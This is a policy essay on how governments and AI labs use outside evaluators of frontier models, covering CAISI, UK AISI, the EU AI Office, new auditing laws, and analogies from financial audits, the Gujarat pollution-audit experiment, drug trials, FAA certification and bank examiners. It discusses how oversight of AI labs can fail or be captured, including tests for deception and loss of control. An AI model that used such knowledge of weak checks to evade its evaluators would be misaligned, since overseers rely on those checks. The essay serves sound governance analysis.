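In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, tried another way to avoid building a large testing operation. It made an agreement with Scale AI, a company whose research arm evaluates AI models, to develop tests together in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer could have Scale run the tests and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad.

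Scale AI argued that outside testing would help governments as well as developers. Without it, each government would have to build its own testing infrastructure, which would be expensive and slow and would probably not keep up with demand. Outside testing would also let a developer test a model once and share the result with several governments.

The argument is reasonable for routine tests of ability. Private companies already run these well, and the Institute for Progress likewise assigns few government staff to them. But Scale stood to gain from the conclusion, because developers would come to it for testing. The saving was also modest by federal standards. The Institute for Progress estimates that developing tests and standards would cost $24.6M a year, and that running tests and monitoring the field would cost $13.7M. Although the $38.3M total is nearly four times CAISI's annual appropriation,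 it is less than half the price of an F-35 fighter jet.

The agreement did less for public trust. Developers could decide whether to be tested and whether the government saw the result, so a developer with a bad score could withhold it. The government could have limited this problem by requiring every developer to take the test and report the score, but the service would then no longer have been voluntary.

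CAISI ended up running its own tests for the risks that mattered most to national security. Those tests may involve secret information or models without safeguards, which a government would be reluctant to leave to a commercial supplier. The agreement seems to have spared the government some routine testing, but the more sensitive work still needed public staff. Scale's involvement also shows that a government can outsource testing to a commercial supplier rather than a small nonprofit.

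### Europe has legal powers but hires the expertise

The European AI Office has powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models and ask their providers to reduce risks or restrict a model's availability. Even so, the European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* said that the office wanted outside contractors to give it technical help with these enforcement tasks, particularly assessing risks.

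The tender was worth €9.08M, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission divided it into six lots, averaging about €1.5M each. Five cover specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and broader risks to society. Contractors have to hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might happen and what level of risk should prompt action. They also have to build tests that will be private to the Commission, so labs should not be able to train their models on the questions.

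FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the work includes writing tests for frontier models and assessing the models. The consortium's other members include SecureBio (2026), SaferAI and GovAI. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on the lot about wider risks to society (*AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, 2026).

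Judging by the notice, the AI Office seems unable to do all of its job alone yet. But the contracts could make it less dependent on outside groups over time. Once it owns the tests and has helped set the thresholds, its staff could run later assessments themselves. They would still need new tests as models improved, so the clearest evidence that the office has a lasting need for outside help would be another tender for similar work after it had grown.

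Small groups can also form a consortium, as the winners did, to take on government work too big for any one of them. SecureBio can then contribute its knowledge of biology without employing experts on nuclear weapons or European law. Consortia also let governments share specialists, as labs do. SecureBio has worked for both CAISI and the Commission, and SaferAI for both UK AISI and the Commission. This overlap fits the explanation that few people have the necessary skills, but it also suggests that winning one government contract makes it easier to win the next.

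Specialists who work for both governments and labs have a conflict of interest that a bigger government budget would not automatically remove. SecureBio is helping to build tests for the regulator that oversees Anthropic's general-purpose models in Europe, while also reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report. Keeping the Commission's tests secret protects them only if SecureBio carefully separates the two jobs. The AI Office could bar its contractors from working for labs, but there are so few specialists that it might then struggle to find any who understand frontier models.

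MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the EU also has labs work with outsiders directly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Even a strong AI Office that could test the models itself might want to see what other evaluators had found, so the requirement cannot just be a way to make up for a weak one. What counts as "adequate" will matter a great deal, because Apollo's three days with Astra might be enough for one type of test and far too little for another.

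| Body | What its own staff do | What it buys or funds outside | Power over labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests before and after release; safety research | Research grants, a review of its methods, specialist writers | Tests by agreement |
| CAISI | Tests before and after release, including in classified settings | Biological evaluations; earlier, routine tests with Scale AI | Tests by agreement |
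| European AI Office | Enforcement of the AI Act; workshops with contractors | Risk models, private tests and some model assessments | Can evaluate models and restrict their availability |

The AI Office has the most legal power of the three and has contracted out the work closest to model testing, while UK AISI has little legal power and does most of its testing itself. So how much a government delegates doesn't depend only on how seriously it regulates AI.

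### Laws that would make outside checking permanent

Governments can also create demand for outside groups without paying them, by requiring labs to hire independent auditors. Several recent laws and proposals move toward such a requirement.

| Measure | Status | Effect on outside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits from 2028 | Large developers must commission independent compliance audits |
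| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Sets up a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would establish a federal role for IVOs |

The Illinois law has the clearest effect on whether outsourcing persists. From January 1, 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500M will have to commission the audits and publish summaries of them. A small lab can rely entirely on its own staff, but once it grows past the threshold, it must hire an outside auditor. In the make-or-buy theory, growth has the opposite effect, because it is often cheaper for a bigger lab to do the work itself.

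The law does not reserve this work for groups like METR. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety procedures needs access to records and employees, but may not need to know how to test a model for deception. A large accounting or consulting firm could do much of this work, perhaps with a specialist as subcontractor. A lab with weak procedures could also pass its audit if it followed them.

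AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of frontier AI, endorsed the Illinois bill. On AVERI's website, Carly Tryens argues that such laws require auditors to protect security and privacy but give little detail on how. She wants policymakers to require deep access for auditors through secure systems that let them study sensitive material without removing it.

Registries and licences differ from a duty to hire an auditor. A registry shows labs whom they can hire but gives them no reason to hire anyone. An IVO licence adds government oversight of the evaluators, because the government can refuse or withdraw it. The nonprofit Fathom proposed IVO licensing in 2025 and helped to draft parts of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor. Freedman, who heads Fathom, told CNBC that without such oversight, evaluators who depend on the big labs for revenue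 might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the labs happy.

The simple model of auditors' incentives supports Freedman's concern. In this model, an auditor with five equally valuable clients profits from being lenient unless the chance of exposure is above 25%. A government could raise that chance by repeating some of the IVO's tests. It could also assign IVOs to labs, so that a strict IVO would keep its client. Both remedies require officials who know enough to judge the IVO's work.

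An earlier draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan would have had CAISI license the auditors. Frontier companies would have needed a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats did not support the draft because it would also have overridden many state laws.

Both leading labs support IVOs. Anthropic backed the two California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them in September, the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would prefer a federal requirement but that California could help set the rules until one existed. He also met a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act to express support for its IVO provision.

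The labs have reasons to like this approach. One national system would be cheaper to comply with than many state ones, and both companies already work with outside evaluators. A private body that a lab can choose may also seem less threatening than a government agency that can stop a release. These reasons don't make the proposals bad, and Anthropic has also called for a government power to block dangerous models. But the labs' support is weak evidence that private checkers would be stricter than public ones.

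OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, and that private assessors approved by CAISI review the labs periodically. OpenAI says it wants several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper, which is more a preference for divided oversight than a complaint about CAISI's abilities. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed its deadline because it was short of staff, the lab could release the model anyway, so a weak CAISI would let more models through unchecked.

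### Would a government assessor be simpler?

Governments often license private inspectors because they have too much to inspect. The US, for example, approves private assessors for the cloud services that federal agencies use because there are too many services for officials to assess. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) doubts that this reason applies to frontier AI, which has only about five labs, and calls creating a private system "a choice, not a necessity". Khan argues that a government assessor could be quicker to set up than a whole industry of certified private ones. It would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own assessor, and would work closer to the classified information that only governments hold.

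Counting labs understates the work, because each one releases several models, but the workload still looks manageable. If five labs each released eight models a year, and each model needed the 30 person-weeks of review assumed earlier, the reviews would take 1,200 person-weeks, or 27 evaluators working 45 weeks a year. At $350,000 each, they would cost the government about $9.5M. If it had to pay twice as much to attract them, the cost would be about $19M, still within the $20M a year in the House bill. Developing the tests would cost more, but a centre with $100M a year could probably afford both.

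Money is therefore not a good reason to rule out a government assessor in the US, though pay limits and political interference might be. Khan also accepts that the government does not yet have the model access, methods or staff it would need, and would have to recruit from the labs. Those recruits could have the same conflicts of interest as private evaluators who used to work at labs.

Recent events at CAISI strengthen the case for private oversight. According to AP's sources, CAISI officials now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and a White House official said the aim was better coordination. The move could give CAISI more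 influence, as some of its supporters hope, but would also make it harder for the centre to publish something that embarrassed the president.

But these events do not make private evaluators independent. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, told AP that encouraging labs to hire their own evaluators leaves the purpose of government testing unclear. If labs do so and CAISI tests the same models without publishing the results, neither form of testing may be enough to reassure a sceptical public.

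Dividing the work between government and private groups could avoid the worst problems of relying on either alone. Government staff could run the tests that need secret information, while private groups examine the labs' other claims and publish what they find. Officials could repeat a sample of the private tests, and the private groups could criticise the government's methods, as SaferAI did for UK AISI at a cost of about £64,000. Khan thinks a mixed system would be reasonable if the number of models and internal uses keeps growing. It would need more government capacity than the US has now, and outside groups would stay involved even after that capacity existed.

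## Other industries: whether outside checking lasted as firms and agencies grew

AI labs have used outside evaluators for only a few years, which is too short a time to tell whether the practice survives much growth, but other industries have longer records. Large companies employ plenty of accountants but still use outside auditors, so financial auditing is a good test of whether independence explains the use of outsiders. Drug companies hire outsiders mostly for skill and labour. Aviation and banking regulators have long had to check companies that employ far more experts than the regulators do.

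### Financial auditing: the outsiders stayed but did not stay small

A large company may have thousands of accountants, and the New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have internal auditors who check the accountants' work. Yet all these companies still pay an outside firm to audit their accounts. Companies have become far more skilled at accounting over a century, but outside audits have continued, as the independence explanation predicts.

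Legal requirements explain part of this, but American federal law has required such audits only since the 1930s. The economist George Benston found that outside accountants already audited 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, and 94% by 1934, as the federal rules were taking effect. Most listed companies therefore wanted an audit before the law required one, presumably because investors trusted audited accounts more. The law mainly added the reluctant minority, which may have included the companies that most needed checking.

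In 2004 Britain let many more private companies go without an audit, and many small ones did. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that companies that kept their audits tended to get better credit ratings, while those that dropped them got worse ones. A company's choice to be audited gave lenders information that a compulsory audit could not. A law requiring every AI lab to hire an auditor would similarly reduce the credit a lab gets for inviting one in, though it would also cover labs that would rather not be audited.

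Accounting firms grew along with the companies they audited. Eight large firms dominated the American market in the 1980s, and mergers and one collapse left four by 2002. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2003 that those four audited 78% of American public companies, and that the companies they audited made 99% of all public companies' sales. The four now employ more than a million people worldwide. A company with offices in a hundred countries needs an auditor who can send people to most of them, so a small firm could not keep such a client however good its work was.

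An audit firm's size did not guarantee its honesty. Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed, had approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $52M in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. The $52M was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so on DeAngelo's theory of auditor size, Andersen had far more to lose by protecting Enron than by offending it. But the partners in one office may care more about their own largest client than about the whole firm. Andersen's other clients did leave within months of the scandal, as DeAngelo's theory predicts, but too late to prevent the failure.

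An AI evaluator has far fewer clients, so if it lost one of five frontier labs, it could lose access to a fifth of the models it exists to test.

### The Gujarat experiment: who chooses and pays the auditor

After Enron, the United States set up a nonprofit body to oversee auditors and limited the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Even after the Enron reforms, American companies choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

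In every audit market known to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited company hired the auditor directly. They worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state, to create a market where it did not, and ran it as a randomised experiment.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to pay for a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years running, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. Despite these rules, the regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly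 used them. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the usual one. The reform had four parts:

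- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

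Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the usual system, where auditors did not expect to be checked. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured at the same chimney or outlet. The table gives the results, using "soot" for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of fine particles and droplets in the air.

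| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Soot readings in that range in backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| All readings truly within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 61% |
| Further readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |

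The last row divides the false passes by the true violations, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. By this measure, auditors in the usual system passed about two-thirds of violations. They also preferred to report plants as just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean report would have cost more to document and a narrow pass attracted little attention.

The earlier model of certification assumed that an outsider who depended on a lab would pass 65% of unsafe AI models, which happens to match the share of plants over the limit that auditors passed under Gujarat's usual system. It assumed that an independent outsider would pass 33.5%, and the reformed auditors passed a much smaller share than that. If someone is 80% confident that a plant is within the limit, a pass from the usual system raises that confidence to 86%, and a pass from the reformed system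 raises it to 97%.

Nine audit firms worked in both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed rules. So neither the arrival of better auditors nor the size or character of the firms can explain the improvement. This is the experiment's most useful result for AI because it suggests that the terms on which an evaluator works can matter more than what kind of organisation it is, although Gujarat's auditors were private firms without the sense of mission that a safety nonprofit may have.

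The auditors' experience also shows why having many clients is not enough to make an auditor strict. In the earlier model, a team with 15 clients should be strict if a lenient report has more than a 7% chance of losing it the other 14. The official penalties should have created that risk, but the regulator rarely checked. This changed with backchecks, because a team whose 15 plants each had a 20% chance of a repeat visit had a 96% chance of at least one. An AI evaluator that did five reviews a year under the same rule would have only a 67% chance.

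Plants responded to more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the usual system, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

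The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When an inspection found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, it did so in under 10%. In most places, an evaluator's report on an AI lab can't lead to such a penalty, so the lab may react less even if everyone believes the report.

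The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They could not say how much each part contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Auditors' reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised the bonus. They also argue that the parts support each other. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings, and if plants still chose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one.

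METR's refusal of fees matches only one part of the Gujarat reform, since Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and nobody regularly repeats their work. Faculty's arrangement is closer to the usual system, because Anthropic pays it and has other business with Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators argue in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The Gujarat results lend some support to this, though the experiment did not test the effect of other business separately.

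Duflo and colleagues doubt that their exact design would suit every industry. They suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books, and the same would apply to an evaluator learning a lab's systems. They also measured results for only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might have begun colluding with auditors.

The biggest obstacle to copying the experiment in AI is that a second evaluator can't measure a model's danger as directly as a second chemist can measure pollution. Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous because one has found a better way to bring out its abilities. Repeating a test would catch an evaluator that invented or hid results, but it would be much less useful against a danger that neither evaluator knew how to find.

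### Drug trials: outsourcing for skill and labour

Drug companies also rely heavily on outsiders, but not mainly for credibility. They hire contract research organisations (CROs) to do much of the work of running trials, such as recruiting hospitals, monitoring them and processing the results. A CRO works for the drug company, so hiring one does not make the results independent. To sell a new medicine, the company has to convince a regulator, which can inspect the trial sites and analyse the data itself.

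The largest drug companies could easily afford to do this work themselves, but they outsourced more of it to CROs as they grew. The CROs' combined revenue rose from about $7B in 2001 to an estimated $18B in 2007. In 2008 Eli Lilly, already one of the world's biggest drug companies, sold a laboratory site in Indiana to the CRO Covance and agreed to buy $1.6B of services from it over ten years. In 2011 Pfizer chose two CROs as its main partners for clinical trials.

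One reason drug companies use contract research organizations (CROs) is that trials need many people for a limited time. Suppose a trial in 20 countries needs 300 monitors for three years and the drug then fails. A company that had hired them would have to find them other work or lay them off, while a CRO can move them to another client's trial. Growth gives a drug company more trials to move people between, but it also spreads those trials over more diseases and countries, which can make moving people harder. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI labs will take over testing just because they run more tests.

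The economist Pierre Azoulay found that drug companies tended to give CROs the projects that mainly involved collecting data and to keep in-house the projects more likely to produce new knowledge. An AI lab that followed the same pattern would send out its routine tests and keep the unusual investigations. METR's work inside Anthropic is closer to the reverse, which is another sign that saving labour is not the main reason for it.

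CROs also grew large. IQVIA, one of the largest, has more than 80,000 employees, about as many as Pfizer. Drug companies kept outsourcing as they grew, which fits the specialist explanation, but that explanation gives no reason to expect that groups of a few dozen people will keep doing most of the outsourced work.

Small groups do survive in one part of the system. In many large trials, a committee of outside experts, which may have only a handful of members, reviews interim results and can recommend stopping the trial if patients are coming to harm. The company usually appoints and pays the committee, but the company's own trial team does not see those results. The committee's job requires rare expertise, some independence and very little labour. Reviewing a lab's risk report is similar, while running thousands of tests on every new model is more like a CRO's work. AI could develop the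 same division, with large contractors doing most of the testing and small groups judging the evidence.

Drug companies can also transfer some of their legal duties to a CRO. American rules require them to list those duties in writing, and any duty they leave out stays with the company. A CRO that neglects a duty it accepted can face the same regulatory action as the company would. This favours large contractors that can bear the consequences, as blame for AI accidents does.

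Sharing a contractor with a rival is riskier for an AI lab than for a drug company. A drug company usually patents its compound before testing it in people, so a contract research organization that also works for a competitor can do only limited damage. A lab often has no protection for its training methods apart from keeping them secret.

### Aircraft certification: when a government relies on the manufacturer's staff

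A government that lacks experts can rely on a regulated company's own employees instead of outside groups. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of aircraft, but people employed and paid by the manufacturer do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. The Decoder reports that Amodei has named the FAA as a model for testing AI before release. His proposal relies on qualified third parties, so the testing would be more independent of the developer than the FAA's checking is of the manufacturer.

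The main argument for delegation is that the regulator lacks the staff to do all the work itself. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion, or $180,000 per person, to do so. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft best. The staffing argument is much weaker in AI, unless the earlier estimate that five labs would require 27 government evaluators is far too low.

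The FAA delegated more of its checking to manufacturers as aircraft became more complicated, partly because the manufacturers' expertise had grown. It had traditionally approved individual engineers at the manufacturers to do this work. Under a later system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA authorised a whole unit within the company, and Boeing chose the unit's members. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

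Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor made flight-control software repeatedly push the nose down. Several official inquiries examined how the FAA approved the design, and they disagreed about delegation.

In October 2019, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing was testing it adequately. The team also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. But it thought extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed sufficiently involved. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transport secretary called the existing system effective but recommended improvements.

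The House transportation committee's Democratic majority was much harsher in September 2020. It blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Among respondents doing delegated work, 39% said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

According to the inquiries, pressure on Boeing's employees made them less likely to report problems, and the FAA's lack of knowledge made it less likely to notice when they didn't. A government that lets labs test their own models would need enough expertise of its own to notice such omissions, so delegation saves it less than it might seem.

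Congress tightened the system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve the individuals who do delegated work, and it faces more limits on delegating new safety-critical features. In January 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, the FAA said it would consider moving some delegated work to independent third parties. It raised this possibility after people had lost confidence in Boeing, although Boeing still had far more aircraft engineers than any outside group could offer.

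The FAA had about five years to examine the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. Anthropic released five models in about six weeks in the autumn of 2026. At that pace, even a well-staffed AI regulator would have to rely more than the FAA does on automated tests and standing access to models.

### Bank examiners: the comparison that Anthropic prefers

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited these bank examiners as a precedent for giving outsiders employee-like access. According to the summary in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company argues that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so someone has to be inside to notice dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

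Federal examiners have inspected national banks since the 1860s, and the banks' own large risk departments have not replaced them. The United States has more than 7,000 bank examiners, who check over 2,500 bank holding companies a year. Resident examiners work at one large bank for years at a time. They read its internal reports, question its staff and help rate its condition.

There is some evidence that inside access helps examiners. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied confidential ratings of American bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. They predicted each rating from earlier ratings, financial figures and market data, which together explained 70–80% of the variation. Ratings departed further from the predictions when examiners had more access to private information. This suggests that examiners learn things outsiders can't see, although a different rating is not necessarily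 a more accurate one.

Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some examiners were consistently stricter than others, whatever information they had. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that the examiner's identity helped predict a bank's rating, even with the bank's condition held constant. Banking has had far longer than AI to settle its methods. If its examiners still disagree, a lab's reputation could depend heavily on which few people an evaluator sends, which is a good reason to have more than one evaluator.

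The table compares resident examiners with METR's team at Anthropic. The examiner numbers are for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of several American bank regulators, at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Law | Agreement with the company |
| Employer | Bank regulator | Nonprofit |
| Powers | Regulator can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | Can publish its findings |
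| Who sees the findings | Mainly the bank and its regulators | The public, apart from redactions |
| People | About 65 | 6 |

The legal difference matters most. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people and has only authority that the company could take away. The point about authority is hard to rebut, since banks cannot dismiss their examiners. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. A month after the essay came out, Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without approval (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*), and METR has since used its position to contradict the company in public.

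METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner does. Ratings of individual banks are confidential, and an examiner who published one could face prosecution. But a bank regulator can order a bank to stop taking too much risk without having to persuade the public, while METR can only persuade. A lab that modeled its outside checks closely on bank examination could end up with evaluators who had neither the examiners' powers nor METR's right to publish.

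METR has one person for every 880 Anthropic employees, while the Comptroller's office had one examiner for every 4,000 employees at JPMorgan in 2012, when the bank employed about 260,000 people. By simple proportion, then, the objection about numbers is weaker than it looks. But many of JPMorgan's employees worked in ordinary branches, other regulators also had examiners there, and the bank had to file standard reports that made the job easier. Jacob Krell, the security executive quoted in Global Security Mag, expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Anthropic is in early talks with several more evaluators, including Hugging Face. Adding them would help if the evaluators divided the work sensibly.

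Even a large number of examiners can miss problems too. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades by a small group in London, although many examiners worked inside the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had given its regulator incomplete information about the trades. Evaluators embedded in an AI lab could similarly miss a dangerous experiment if nobody told them which team to visit.

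Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled its assets between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, then failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open. In its review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not fully understood the risks as the bank grew, and had not pushed hard enough when they did find problems. The bank grew slowly compared with an AI lab. Legal powers would make METR's warnings harder to ignore, but someone would still have to use those powers quickly.

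In banking, the Comptroller's office gets most of its money from compulsory fees on the banks it supervises. A bank that dislikes a finding cannot withhold the fee, so this resembles Gujarat's central fund more than Anthropic's contract with Accenture. Secure funding was not enough, though, because for years some banks could choose a different regulator by changing their type of licence. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did so in 2007 and moved to an agency with a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis.

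Bank examiners see confidential information about competing banks over their careers, and the law punishes them if they reveal it, whereas only contracts bind METR's staff. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally keeps the architecture of its models from METR because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic has also separated the embedded team from METR researchers who work with it on other projects. Until evaluators have a similar legal duty of secrecy, labs will have a fair reason to show them less than a bank must show its examiners.
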